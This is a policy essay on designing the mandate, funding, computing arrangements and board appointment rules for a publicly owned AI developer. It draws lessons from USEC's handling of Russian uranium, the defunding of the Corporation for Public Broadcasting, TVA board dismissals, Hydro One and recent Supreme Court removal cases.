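The Russian deal was among the most important disarmament projects of the 1990s. The United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (Falkenrath, 1996) put the price at about $11.9 billion. Russia would dilute the uranium until it was useful in reactors but not in bombs. The U.S. government made USEC its executive agent, which bought the diluted uranium and resold it to power companies.

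This gave USEC a reason to buy as little Russian fuel as it could. The Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* points out that Russian fuel replaced USEC's own output, leaving the same fixed costs to spread over less production. Richard Miller, an analyst for the plant workers' union, told the hearing that for most of the year an extra unit of enrichment cost USEC about $60 to produce and $88 to buy from Russia. USEC put the resulting loss at roughly $100 million a year.

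The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, told the hearing that the conflict was already visible while the government owned USEC. He testified that USEC refused Russia's offer to sell much more uranium and paid "hush money" to keep the agreement secret. Its representatives then assured officials, some of whom already knew about the agreement, that they would never slow the flow of uranium.

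If Stiglitz was right, public ownership was not enough to make USEC put national security first. The Arms Control Association adds that USEC accepted material from only 13.4 tonnes of weapons uranium in 1997, even though the government tried to make it perform. But that figure is weaker evidence against USEC than it looks, because Russia stopped deliveries for much of that year. *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that Russia did so because it could not sell the natural uranium it received as part of its payment.

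Congress authorised USEC's sale in 1996, subject to eight preconditions, according to *Obama Nominee's Past Includes Botched Privatization of Uranium Company* (Harper's, 2009). The law was inconsistent about how to rank the sale's objectives. Under one section of the U.S. Code, the sale had to protect the domestic uranium industry, and had to raise the most money only "to the extent not inconsistent with such purposes". The next section required the board to choose terms that would both raise the most money and protect the industry, without ranking the two, so a board that wanted to put price first could cite that section.

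Many of the people involved stood to gain from a sale. According to Miller, the board's financial adviser would earn an extra $7.5 million if the sale went through, and Timbers's basic salary rose from $325,000 to $600,000 a year afterwards. When one director asked for a briefing from national security staff, he was told that it "might inflame the market". In July 1998 the board voted three to one, with one abstention, to sell USEC on the stock market, and the government received nearly $1.9 billion.

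Stiglitz had argued against the sale inside government and then in public. He thought a private USEC would put its shareholders first, and they would gain if it bought less Russian uranium. He doubted that regulation, or the threat of losing its exclusive role, would be enough to control it. He also expected little benefit from the sale, since USEC had already made most of the available savings and faced few competitors. He gave little weight to the money raised, because the government was giving up future income in exchange.

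Fourteen months after the sale, USEC told the government that it might resign as executive agent unless it received $200 million over two years. The Energy Department doubted USEC's figures and refused to pay. USEC stayed on because it concluded that it would lose more by leaving. A committee that oversaw the deal was supposed to have a procedure for choosing a replacement, but GAO found that it had none when USEC threatened to resign.

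USEC also escaped one of its fixed constraints. Under an agreement with the Treasury, it could not close either plant before 2005 unless certain events occurred, such as its credit rating falling below investment grade. In February 2000, USEC announced that it would buy back 20 million shares, despite poor earnings. The rating agencies downgraded it that month, and in June it announced that it would stop enriching uranium at the Ohio plant. Miller accused USEC of planning the downgrade. Timbers blamed falling prices and rising power costs, which were real. Whatever the motive, the agreement was seriously flawed because USEC's own decisions could help cause the event that released it.

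### The defence of USEC, and its bankruptcy

USEC's defenders had a good case on deliveries. Timbers told the hearing that USEC had bought fuel made from the equivalent of more than 3,000 warheads and was ahead of the original schedule. Officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Energy Department told GAO that USEC had performed satisfactorily, because it had always paid Russia and accepted shipments on time. Russia's trouble selling its natural uranium caused three of the five delays up to 2000.

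Timbie's *Energy from Bombs* (2004) gives the fullest reply, though Timbie was a senior State Department adviser and so was partly defending his own department's work. He traces the trouble over natural uranium mainly to American trade restrictions, which predated the sale, and notes that a 1997 agreement allowed the government to replace USEC. But he also reports that news of USEC's large uranium stocks ended a commercial solution just before the sale, and that Congress then had to provide $325 million to buy uranium from Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* blamed both governments but saw Washington's preference for commercial interests as the main obstacle.

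Russia completed the 500 tonnes in 2013, so Stiglitz's worst fear did not come true. He was right that USEC would put its shareholders first and use the deal to seek public money. The deal survived partly because the government kept stepping in with money, diplomacy and changes to trade rules.

USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. It had promised investors a new laser method of enrichment, then abandoned it within a year of the sale. That left it with machinery from the 1950s, while its European rivals used centrifuges that needed about 90 per cent less electricity, according to the Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*. By late 2013 it had received $257 million in federal aid in two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, but the government had repeatedly refused it about $2 billion in loan guarantees, Physics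 Today reported in *US falling behind in uranium enrichment* (2014).

Old technology explains the bankruptcy better than mixed objectives do. The Hartford Business Journal's *A fiscal nuclear meltdown* argues that privatisation came too late. A publicly owned corporation would have had the same costly plants, although the government might have paid to replace them.

The conflict over Russian uranium is the more useful warning for an AI developer. Suppose a government made the example corporation the only buyer of AI models for public hospitals, while the corporation also sold its own models. The corporation would have a reason to reject a rival's safer model, just as USEC had a reason to turn down Russian fuel. Shelby Brewer, another witness at the hearing, suggested that the government take back USEC's security role and leave it to run its business. The same solution would work here, with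 a separate body buying models for the hospitals.

### A draft mandate

The example corporation gets most of its money from a grant, so it would make little sense to give it profit as its main objective. Its mandate could combine a public purpose with a financial limit and a few fixed constraints:

1. The corporation's purpose is to develop and supply AI systems for the benefit of the public.
2. When the board decides whether to release a model, it must count the expected harm to the public in full, whether or not the corporation would have to pay for that harm.
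3. The corporation must not release a model that fails the safety conditions in this Act, whatever the commercial cost.
4. Subject to clauses 1 to 3, the corporation must keep its spending within its income, including its grant, over every period of five years.
5. If the minister wants a service that the board would not otherwise provide, the minister must publish a written agreement and pay the full cost. The minister may not pay the corporation to comply with clause 3.

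Clause 2 changes the result of the testing example, because the board would have to weigh 75 million of avoided harm, instead of 7.5 million, against the cost of waiting. It also does not require the corporation to keep testing indefinitely once the safety conditions are met, since the extra year that costs 200 million and avoids 5 million of harm would fail the same comparison. The five-year period in clause 4 makes the delay easier for the board to absorb, because 50 million is 2.5 per cent of one year's budget but only 0.5 per cent of five years' spending.

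"The benefit of the public" is still a vague phrase, and a minister could use it to justify the data centre in the marginal constituency. Under Clause 5, the minister would have to pay for the data centre openly if the board refused to build it. The ban on paying the corporation to comply with its safety conditions is a response to USEC's request in 1999. A corporation that could charge for obeying those conditions would have a reason to threaten to break them.

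## Securing money, computing power and staff without handing over control

A government that has no power to give a corporation orders may still decide how much money it gets, what it can pay its staff and how many chips it can use. An Act can make the use of these powers slower and more public, but it can rarely remove them, because few public developers could cover their costs from sales alone.

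### Where the money comes from

| Source | Who decides the amount | How a displeased government could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grant | Finance ministry and legislature, every year | Cut it or delay approving it |
| Multi-year settlement | The same bodies, every few years | Threaten worse terms at renewal, or cancel it |
| Earmarked levy | The legislature sets the rate; the payers' sales determine the yield | Lower the rate or divert the proceeds |
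| Borrowing under a statutory limit | Lenders, up to a ceiling in the Act | Refuse to raise the ceiling |
| Government contracts | Each ministry that buys | Cancel, decline to renew or add conditions |
| Sales to others | Customers | Few direct means |

A board that receives only an annual grant cannot safely sign a ten-year lease on a data centre. A multi-year settlement solves that problem but gives ministers great influence as the renewal date approaches. A rolling settlement is better because the legislature approves the grant for two or three years ahead each year, so the funding never runs out all at once.

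An earmarked levy is a tax whose proceeds go to one purpose. A 2 per cent levy on AI sales would need taxable sales of 60 billion a year to replace the example corporation's grant of 1.2 billion, and a small country would not have sales that large. The levy would also give the corporation a stake in its rivals' growth, because it would lose income if the industry slowed down for safety reasons.

Borrowing suits equipment that earns money for decades, such as a dam. Even so, GAO, Congress's auditor, warned that new technology, regulation or a change in demand could stop the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) from reducing its debt as planned. AI chips, by contrast, go out of date within a few years. If the example corporation borrowed 1 billion at 5 per cent and repaid it over five years, it would pay about 231 million a year, or 77 per cent of its sales outside government. Lenders would agree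 only if they expected the government to keep paying the grant.

Government contracts look like ordinary trade, so political pressure through them is harder to see. A ministry can stop buying for political reasons and blame the price. It can also ask for changes to the product. Such requests are reasonable when a hospital wants shorter answers, but much less so when a ministry wants less critical answers about its own record. The Act could let public customers set requirements for the version they buy, but not for the version offered to everyone else.

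Funding from sales to others gives ministers the least control. TVA takes in $14.2 billion a year, almost all of it from selling electricity to 153 local utilities and around 60 large industrial users, according to *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B* (Dassow, 2026). An AI developer could not count on such steady customers, because firms can often change AI suppliers far more easily than towns can change power suppliers.

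### What 2 billion a year can buy

Suppose the example corporation divides its budget like this:

- 400 million for 1,000 staff, at an average cost of 400,000 each
- 1 billion for data centres, chips and electricity, mostly under long contracts
- 600 million for everything else, including extra computing power for large training runs, data and outside testing

If the corporation's currency is worth about a dollar, each of the largest technology companies spends more on data centres and chips in a month than the corporation's annual budget. The corporation might set aside 300 million of its flexible money for one large training run a year, much less than the billion or more that the largest models already cost in 2025.

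A budget of this size could still support a useful developer, and it is far more than the £250 million of seed money proposed for a British AI Corporation. A corporation with this budget could train medium-sized models, adapt models whose weights other developers have published, build systems for hospitals or for languages that private firms neglect, and employ a strong testing team. But it would have little influence over when the most powerful systems appear.

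A 30 per cent cut in the grant would remove 360 million, or 18 per cent of the budget. Because salaries and long contracts commit 1.4 billion, the cut would fall almost entirely on the remaining 600 million and reduce it by 60 per cent. The board would have to cancel the big training run and save another 60 million, perhaps by cutting outside testing. To replace the lost grant, the corporation would have to raise its other sales from 300 million to 660 million.

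The government also controls the contracts, which bring its share of the corporation's income to 1.7 billion, or 85 per cent. If it cut the contracts by 30 per cent as well, the total loss would be 510 million, leaving only 90 million of flexible money. A minister could make these cuts without mentioning any model, but the directors would probably guess which one the minister objected to.

A reserve would give the board time to resist. Covering the 360 million for two years would take 720 million, which a corporation could save in just over seven years by setting aside 5 per cent of its budget each year. The finance ministry would be tempted to cut the grant because of the reserve, so the Act should let the corporation keep its savings up to a stated limit and forbid the minister to consider them when proposing the next grant.

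### The expectation of rescue

A government can also do damage by paying too readily. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms under socialism that made losses year after year and survived because the state covered them. He called this a soft budget constraint, meaning that an organisation's income does not really limit its spending because its managers expect a rescue.

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares the constraint with other commitment problems, in which a threat makes sense when it is made but not when it has to be carried out. Suppose a training run would produce a model worth 700 million to the public. The managers expect the run to cost 800 million but tell the government 600 million, and the government agrees to pay.

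- Value the government expects at the start: 700 million − 600 million = a gain of 100 million
- Its choice once the 600 million is gone: pay 200 million more for a model worth 700 million, or get nothing
- Final result: 700 million − 800 million = a loss of 100 million

The government pays the extra 200 million because the first 600 million is lost either way. Managers who foresee this have no reason to estimate costs honestly. Estimates can be too low even if nobody lies, because optimistic people will put forward the most attractive projects.

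A rescue also reduces the corporation's independence. The government can attach conditions to the extra 200 million that it could not have imposed under the Act, and it can do so when the board cannot refuse. Such dependence can last a long time, as it did for the United States Enrichment Corporation, which ended up asking for federal aid and loan guarantees.

Refusing all rescues would be a poor rule for an AI developer, because a corporation about to run out of money has a strong incentive to release a model before its testers have finished. A better rule would be to fund large training runs in stages, have outside engineers check the cost before each payment, and require a public vote for any money beyond the agreed total. The Act should also name who would take charge of the model weights and keep essential services running if the corporation failed. Otherwise, once hospitals depend on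 the corporation's models, nobody will believe a threat to let it close.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) distributed federal money to American public radio and television stations. It closely resembled a statutory corporation because Congress authorised it by an Act in 1967, but its first directors set it up as a private non-profit body, and by law it was not a government agency. The U.S. Code still includes the aim of giving public broadcasting "maximum protection from extraneous interference and control".

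The Act's main protection was a ban on federal interference. In *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump* (2025), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described it as forbidding federal departments and officials to exercise "any direction, supervision, or control" over CPB. But the section itself, *Federal interference or control* (2022) in the U.S. Code, provides only that nothing in that part of the law authorises such control. A president who claimed a power from another source could argue that the section did not take it away. An AI developer's Act should state plainly that no minister or official may control the corporation except as the Act provides.

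CPB's funding was weaker from the start. The Carnegie Commission, whose report led to the 1967 Act, had recommended a tax on television sales so that CPB would not depend on yearly decisions by Congress. Congress chose to set the funding yearly instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025). From 1975 it reduced this dependence by approving the money two years ahead, and by the spring of 2025 it had already promised CPB $535 million for each of the next two budget years.

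On 28 April 2025, a White House official emailed three of CPB's five sitting directors that their positions were "terminated effective immediately". The next day, a member of President Trump's cost-cutting team asked the other two for a meeting about assigning a team to CPB. CPB sued. On 1 May, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding NPR and PBS, the national radio and television networks, saying their news coverage was biased.

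On 8 June, Moss declined to issue an emergency order against the dismissals, in a ruling that partly favoured both sides. CPB (2025) announced that the court had recognised its independence and that its directors would stay, because its bylaws required a two-thirds vote to remove a director. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, also understood the ruling to mean that they could keep their seats. *DC Judge Won't Intervene In CPB Board Firings* (Sullivan, 2025) reported that Trump had probably had the authority to dismiss the three directors, and that CPB had changed its rules afterwards to protect directors in future. The dispute arose because the Act covered removal only for directors who missed too many meetings.

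By the time of the ruling, Trump had already asked Congress to cancel the money through a procedure presidents rarely use. Fortune (2025) reported that the Senate voted 51 to 48 and the House 216 to 213 to withdraw nearly $1.1 billion, everything CPB was due to receive over the two years. The cancellation became law on 24 July. Senators drafting the next year's budget also left CPB out, and on 1 August CPB announced that it would wind down. Its directors voted unanimously on 10 December to dissolve it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026), and announced the result on 5 January 2026. MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) notes that they could have kept it in existence as an empty shell.

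On 31 March 2026, Judge Moss ruled in *NPR v. Trump* (2026) on the order against NPR and PBS. He declared the core of the order unconstitutional because he found that the president had intended to punish the networks for their journalism, according to The National Law Journal's *Boutrous Social Media Helps Gibson Dunn Capsize Trump's EO Against NPR* (2026). CPB had shut down months earlier, and the ruling did not restore the money Congress had withdrawn.

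The advance funding was the protection that failed. The ban on interference and the bylaws gave CPB some defence in court against the president and his officials, but neither applied to Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a president's request to cancel spending needs only a simple majority. The tax that the Carnegie Commission wanted would probably have been only slightly harder to remove, since Congress can also change taxes by simple majority under its budget rules.

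Advance funding still helped CPB plan and protected it from delays in the yearly budget. A drafter could strengthen advance funding by having the money paid earlier. Congress cancelled money it had promised but not yet paid, and the Treasury administered the fund that held CPB's appropriations. If the Act required the government to pay each year's grant into the corporation's own account twelve months ahead, a hostile majority would have to pass a law to take the money back. It could still do that, but the corporation would have a year to find other funds or close safely.

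The local stations depended less on federal funding than CPB itself did. In 2024 CPB's main grants supplied 10.6 per cent of public television's revenue and 6 per cent of public radio's. The Congressional Research Service expected that some stations might close and others would find new income. The example corporation gets 60 per cent of its income from a grant, so its position seems much closer to CPB's than to the stations'.

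### The pay limit at the Tennessee Valley Authority

TVA funds itself through its own sales, so no president can withhold its funding in this way, but it has come under pressure over pay. In March 2026 Trump sent its board a memorandum, the White House's *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), proposing a cap of $500,000 a year on total pay, including bonuses, for everyone at TVA, including the chief executive.

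The memorandum opens with "I hereby direct" but requires very little of the board. The board had to consider the limit within 90 days and report to the president within 120. It was to adopt the limit only "as appropriate and if consistent with its annual survey", and the text calls the limit "recommended" for new pay agreements. The wording is cautious because a presidential memorandum cannot override the *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933*, which gives decisions on pay to the board. The Act requires the board to base those decisions on a yearly survey of similar jobs in private industry, public utilities and government, and to take recruitment into account.

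However, the Act lists the employers that the survey must cover but does not specify how much weight each should get. Trump used this gap to tell the board to give more weight to government salaries.

The limit's practical effect went well beyond its legal effect. According to *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace* (Camacho, 2026), it would have reduced the pay of more than 200 employees, including a cut of over 90 per cent for the chief executive, Don Moul. Moul announced his resignation within weeks. Energy Central reported that by the end of May TVA had cut 15 executive posts and frozen executive pay, though TVA planned to follow market medians and seemed reluctant to adopt a fixed limit. The new chief executive, Mike Skaggs, whose appointment became permanent in November (Dassow, 2026, *Mike Skaggs takes permanent TVA CEO role. Tom Rice selected president*), has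 a salary of exactly $500,000. He can earn another $499,000 for performance, so his total pay could reach almost twice the proposed limit. His pay package is still the lowest since Congress created the post in 2006.

Trump had demanded the same limit in August 2020 and warned every federally appointed board, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported. That time the board later raised the chief executive's pay, from 37 to 28 per cent below the market median, according to the Daily Journal. The law on pay was the same in both episodes, but Trump had dismissed directors in 2025, and his own appointees held a majority by the time of the memorandum (Camacho (2026), in *Trump asks TVA to cut CEO's salary by over 90%*). The comparison is imperfect because Trump had left office when the earlier board approved the rise.

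There is a case for limiting executive pay. The White House points out that the president earns $400,000, and public bodies lose trust when their managers earn millions. Skaggs also took the job on the reduced terms. But public bodies tend to find ways around strict limits. When the law capped TVA salaries, TVA tried to pay its executives extra under another name, which GAO found unlawful. Congress removed the cap in 2004. The Chattanooga Times Free Press reported that 25 executives had base salaries above $500,000 by 2011.

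A pay limit of $500,000 would not affect most of the example corporation's staff, who cost $400,000 each on average. It would matter for a few dozen senior researchers, to whom private laboratories can offer millions a year, much of it in shares. Hiring 50 of them at $2 million each would cost $75 million a year more than paying them the limit, or 3.75 per cent of the budget. They would cover the difference if they made the corporation's $1 billion of spending on data centres and chips 7.5 per cent more productive. Some good researchers would accept less to do public work, but the corporation could not rely on them alone. Private laboratories also want testers who can find dangerous abilities in a model, so a limit could weaken the safety work as much as the research.

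The example corporation's Act could require a yearly pay survey like TVA's, but with private AI developers named among the employers surveyed and an outside statistician setting the survey's weights. The corporation would publish the number of staff in each pay band. Ministers could argue for a smaller total pay bill when negotiating the grant, but they would have no say over any individual's pay.

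### Computing power from a ministry

Some governments may prefer to give a public developer time on state-owned computers instead of money to buy its own. This is cheaper if the machines already exist, but it also lets the ministry that runs them pressure the developer in ways that don't appear in a budget.

Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips for 90 days, but after it starts, the ministry says it needs 3,000 of them for urgent research. If the ministry took them on the first day, the run would take almost 129 days on the remaining 7,000 chips, and the model would be about 39 days late. No legislature would have voted on this, and the corporation's grant would be unchanged. The ministry might have a good reason, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it did.

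The amounts on offer can also be smaller than they sound. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund offers a start-up a million hours of processor time. A run on 10,000 chips uses 240,000 hours a day, so it would use up the million in just over four days.

Renting from private companies reduces the ministry's power but creates another dependence, because several of the largest suppliers of computing power develop AI models themselves. A foreign supplier may also have to obey its own government, as the cut-off of Claude Fable 5 showed. The example corporation would be safest owning or leasing enough chips for its everyday work and safety testing, and using shared public machines only for the largest runs.

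For those runs, the corporation needs a contract that a court can enforce. The contract should guarantee a number of chips for a fixed period and allow interruptions only in emergencies that it defines. Whoever orders an interruption should have to publish within a few days the reason and the number of chips taken, and give the corporation the lost time back. The operator should have no right to inspect the models or the training data, since a ministry that can see a model before its release can also object to it.

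## Appointing and removing the board

A cash reserve or an enforceable contract for chips protects a corporation only if its directors are willing to rely on it. A government that can fill the board with allies, or dismiss directors who resist, can get its way without cutting the corporation's grant.

### Who chooses the directors

The simplest rule lets the responsible minister appoint anyone. Appointments are then quick, and voters know whom to blame for a bad board, but the minister can give a seat to an unqualified party donor. An Act can instead require the minister to choose from a shortlist drawn up by an independent panel. The panel is little use if the minister also picks its members, so the Act should reserve the panel's seats for the holders of specified posts, such as the head of the national science academy and the state auditor.

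The legislature can also confirm each appointment. In a parliamentary system the government usually has a majority, so confirmation publicizes appointments but seldom blocks them. Requiring a two-thirds vote would give the opposition a veto, which it could also use to keep seats empty.

Another option is to split the power to appoint directors. The Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816, had 25 directors. The president appointed five and private stockholders chose the rest, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). An AI developer without shareholders could give seats to universities and public hospitals instead. If the minister appointed only four of nine directors, no government could appoint a majority. But voters would have no sure way to change the direction of a body they pay for, and the universities might use their seats to get cheap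 computing time.

The Tennessee Valley Authority Act requires directors to have management experience in a large organisation, and seven of the nine must live in the region it serves. An AI developer also needs at least two directors who have trained or tested large models. Otherwise, the board would depend on managers to tell it whether a worrying test result mattered. Few people qualify, and many of them own shares in private laboratories. The developer's founding Act should require those appointed to sell these shares.

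Expert bodies can still end up with political appointees. Justice Neil Gorsuch gave an example in his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. William Humphrey joined the FTC in 1925 after failing to win a Senate seat. His main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the party in power, and he had close ties to timber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed.

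The board, not the minister, should appoint and dismiss the chief executive, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's board does. The chief executive decides who works on which model and what the directors hear about it. A minister who chose that person could influence the corporation without replacing any directors.

### How long a new government waits

A majority of the example corporation's nine directors is five, and three seats come up every two years. If every director serves a full term, a new government gains seats like this:

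- At the first expiry, up to two years after it takes office, it has appointed three of the nine.
- At the second expiry, two years later, it has appointed six.
- At the third expiry, after another two years, it has appointed all nine.

A government that takes office just after a set of terms expires waits almost four years to appoint a majority of the board, which may be its whole time in power, while one that takes office just before an expiry waits two. In a country with fixed elections every four years, the Act could make terms expire one year and three years after each election. Every new government would then wait one year to fill its first three seats and three years to appoint a majority.

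| Board design | Wait for a majority if directors serve full terms |
|---|---|
| Nine seats, four-year terms, all expiring together | Up to 4 years |
| Nine seats, six-year terms, three expiring every two years | 2 to 4 years |
| Nine seats, nine-year terms, one expiring every year | 4 to 5 years |
| Seven seats, 14-year terms, one expiring every two years | 6 to 8 years |
| Any of these, with removal at will | As long as it takes to appoint replacements |

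Members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, which helps run the American central bank, serve 14-year terms. With terms that long, the board of an AI developer would change too slowly. A director appointed in 2013 would still be voting on which models to release, and a government could win two elections on a promise to change the corporation without being able to appoint a majority of its board.

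Early departures shorten all these waits. Suppose each director has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year. A government that had just missed one expiry would gain its majority in two years instead of four if at least two of the six directors whose terms ran past the next expiry left early. The chance of that happening is about 32 per cent. A minister can raise it without dismissing anyone by making directors' lives unpleasant, so turnover is a useful sign of how independent a board is.

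Staggered terms are almost worthless when the minister can remove board members at will, because the minister needs to replace only five of them. In *Cook*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the end date of an unprotected term as a ceiling on an officer's time in the job, "not a floor".

The quorum, the number of directors who must take part for a decision to count, needs the same care. If the quorum is five and a majority of those present decides, a new government's first three appointees could dismiss the chief executive at a meeting attended by only five directors. To prevent that, the Act could require five votes, whatever the attendance, to dismiss the chief executive or release a major model.

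A government can also stop a board from working by leaving seats empty. If it made no appointments, the example corporation's board would fall to six directors at the first expiry and three at the second, too few for a quorum. The Act could let directors stay on until their successors arrive, but directors serving past their terms would have a reason to please the minister, who could replace them at any time. It would help to limit these extensions to six months, after which the independent panel would fill the seat itself.

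### The Tennessee Valley Authority's coal plants

TVA's board has nine seats, five-year terms and a quorum of five. The president appoints the directors and the Senate confirms them. The TVA Act mentions two ways to remove a director. The president must dismiss one who lets politics influence hiring, and Congress may remove one by a resolution of both houses. Later Supreme Court decisions make Congress's removal power very doubtful.

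The Act does not state whether the president may dismiss a director for any other reason. President Franklin Roosevelt did so in 1938, removing TVA's chairman, Arthur Morgan, who had accused two fellow directors of wrongdoing and refused to give Roosevelt his evidence. Morgan sued and lost. In 1940 a federal appeals court held that TVA's work was mainly executive and that the two routes listed in the Act did not take away the president's general power to remove directors. TVA's directors have therefore never had secure legal protection against dismissal, although for decades presidents rarely attempted it.

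In February 2019, shortly before TVA's board voted on closing Paradise 3, a coal unit in Kentucky, President Trump publicly urged it to consider all factors before closing "viable power plants". A company run by one of his prominent donors supplied coal to the unit. Three days after Trump's statement, the board voted five to two to close the unit. Trump had appointed four of the seven directors, so at least two of his appointees voted against his wishes.

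Trump dismissed two directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in August 2020, including the chairman, whom he had appointed. He objected to TVA's plan to outsource technology jobs to companies that used foreign workers. TVA dropped the plan within days.

The dismissals of 2025 went further. TVA had six directors at the start of the year because several terms had expired. Trump dismissed Michelle Moore in late March, chairman Joe Ritch around 1 April, and Beth Geer in June. Reports of the dates differ by a few days. Ritch's dismissal left four directors, too few for a quorum. Managers could still run the power plants under authority the board had already delegated, but nobody could approve major new plans.

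Four new directors chosen by Trump took their seats in January 2026. They restored the quorum, which the board had lacked for about nine months, and gave Trump's appointees a majority of the seven sitting directors. On 11 February the board voted to keep open two large coal plants in Tennessee, Kingston and Cumberland. TVA had decided to close both by the end of 2028 and replace them with gas plants.

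The reversal has a serious defence. Demand for electricity was rising quickly, partly because of new data centres, and a closure plan based on older forecasts needed another look. In December 2022, TVA had been forced to cut power to customers for the first time, during a freeze. Trump had also campaigned openly for coal. TVA's customers have no vote on its board, and most cannot choose another supplier. Chief Justice John Roberts made the general argument for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Slaughter*, writing that when officials use power badly, the people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". He added that officials insulated from the president often become more dependent on Congress instead of escaping politics.

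Critics of the reversal have strong arguments too. Both units at Cumberland failed in the 2022 freeze, so keeping old coal plants does not guarantee supply. The original decisions followed long environmental reviews and public comment, but the new majority reversed them within weeks of taking its seats. A president who wants different policies can wait for terms to expire and explain his choices to the Senate. Dismissing directors instead left a public utility without a working board for most of a year.

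Appointing a majority does not guarantee obedience, since Trump's appointees already held a majority in 2019, when the board voted against him on coal. Directors who disagreed with him in 2026 had much more reason to expect dismissal, because they knew by then that he would dismiss directors, including his own appointees. The rise in demand may also explain part of the change between the two votes, and nobody can say how the dismissed directors would have voted.

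### Ontario and Hydro One

A corporation can also lose business abroad because politicians control its board. Hydro One runs most of the power lines in the Canadian province of Ontario. By 2018 it was partly private, with the province holding about 47 per cent of its shares. Doug Ford won that year's provincial election after promising to get rid of the chief executive, Mayo Schmidt, whose pay exceeded C$6 million a year.

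Ford's government announced in July, less than two weeks after taking office, that Schmidt would retire and the entire board would resign. The government had a strong bargaining position because an agreement with the company let the province start removing the whole board except the chief executive. The legislature then passed a law giving ministers more control over executive pay.

Hydro One was trying at the time to buy Avista, a utility based in Washington State, for US$5.3 billion including debt. In December 2018 the state's utility regulator rejected the deal, mainly because Ontario's actions had shown that politicians might put provincial interests ahead of Avista's customers. Idaho's regulator also rejected it. Hydro One abandoned the purchase in January 2019 and paid Avista a US$103 million termination fee.

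Ford had a mandate from voters angry about electricity bills, and some analysts thought Avista was overpriced anyway. But his government, which held less than half the shares, had imposed a large cost on the other owners. A wholly public AI developer would have no private shareholders to harm, but it would still have partners, such as a foreign hospital choosing a model to use for ten years or a lender financing a data centre. They would want to know whether a newly elected government could replace everyone who had signed their contract.

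### *Slaughter* and the end of protection at the FTC

Ontario's legislature could have protected Hydro One's directors from dismissal. The US Congress has much less freedom to do this, because the Constitution limits its power to stop a president from removing officials.

The FTC has five commissioners on seven-year terms. The FTC Act allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as for-cause removal. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

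On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the protection of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners from dismissal was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the president needs help to use that power and remains answerable for it, so he must be able to dismiss the people who help him. The FTC uses executive power because it makes binding rules, investigates and judges companies, and sues on behalf of the United States.

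The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that began when Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied that precedent broadly to multimember boards.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that the Constitution values stability and fair administration as well as accountability to the president. She warned that other safeguards lose their effect when the president can remove officials at will. For example, the FTC Act allows no more than three commissioners from one party, but only Republicans were left after the dismissals.

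### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose term runs until 2038. The Federal Reserve Act allows governors to be removed only "for cause", but does not list any causes. In August 2025 a housing official accused Cook of falsely claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" and dismissed her by letter five days later. She was the first governor a president had tried to dismiss in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

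A lower court ordered that Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and the justices refused by five votes to four to suspend that order. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, decided the case on the narrow ground that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. He did not decide whether the accusation was true or serious enough to justify removing her, and Trump may try again if he follows the procedure.

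The opinion also guides drafters on what "cause" means. The government argued that almost any concern about conduct or fitness was enough. Cook wanted to limit cause to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. Roberts rejected both readings and set "a substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The main test is whether the stated cause shows unfitness or is an excuse to find someone "more congenial".

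The Federal Reserve escaped the rule in *Slaughter* mainly because of history. Roberts traced its independence to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses deliberately kept outside the president's control. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political management would ruin a national bank's credit. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, and private regional banks help choose its policies. However, in a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

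Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, rejected the comparison with the early banks, arguing that they had no sovereign power and mainly managed their own property, whereas the Federal Reserve's board regulates much of the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the majority as upholding the governors' protection, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the Court should not have reached the constitutional question so early in the case.

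### Could a federal AI corporation have for-cause removal?

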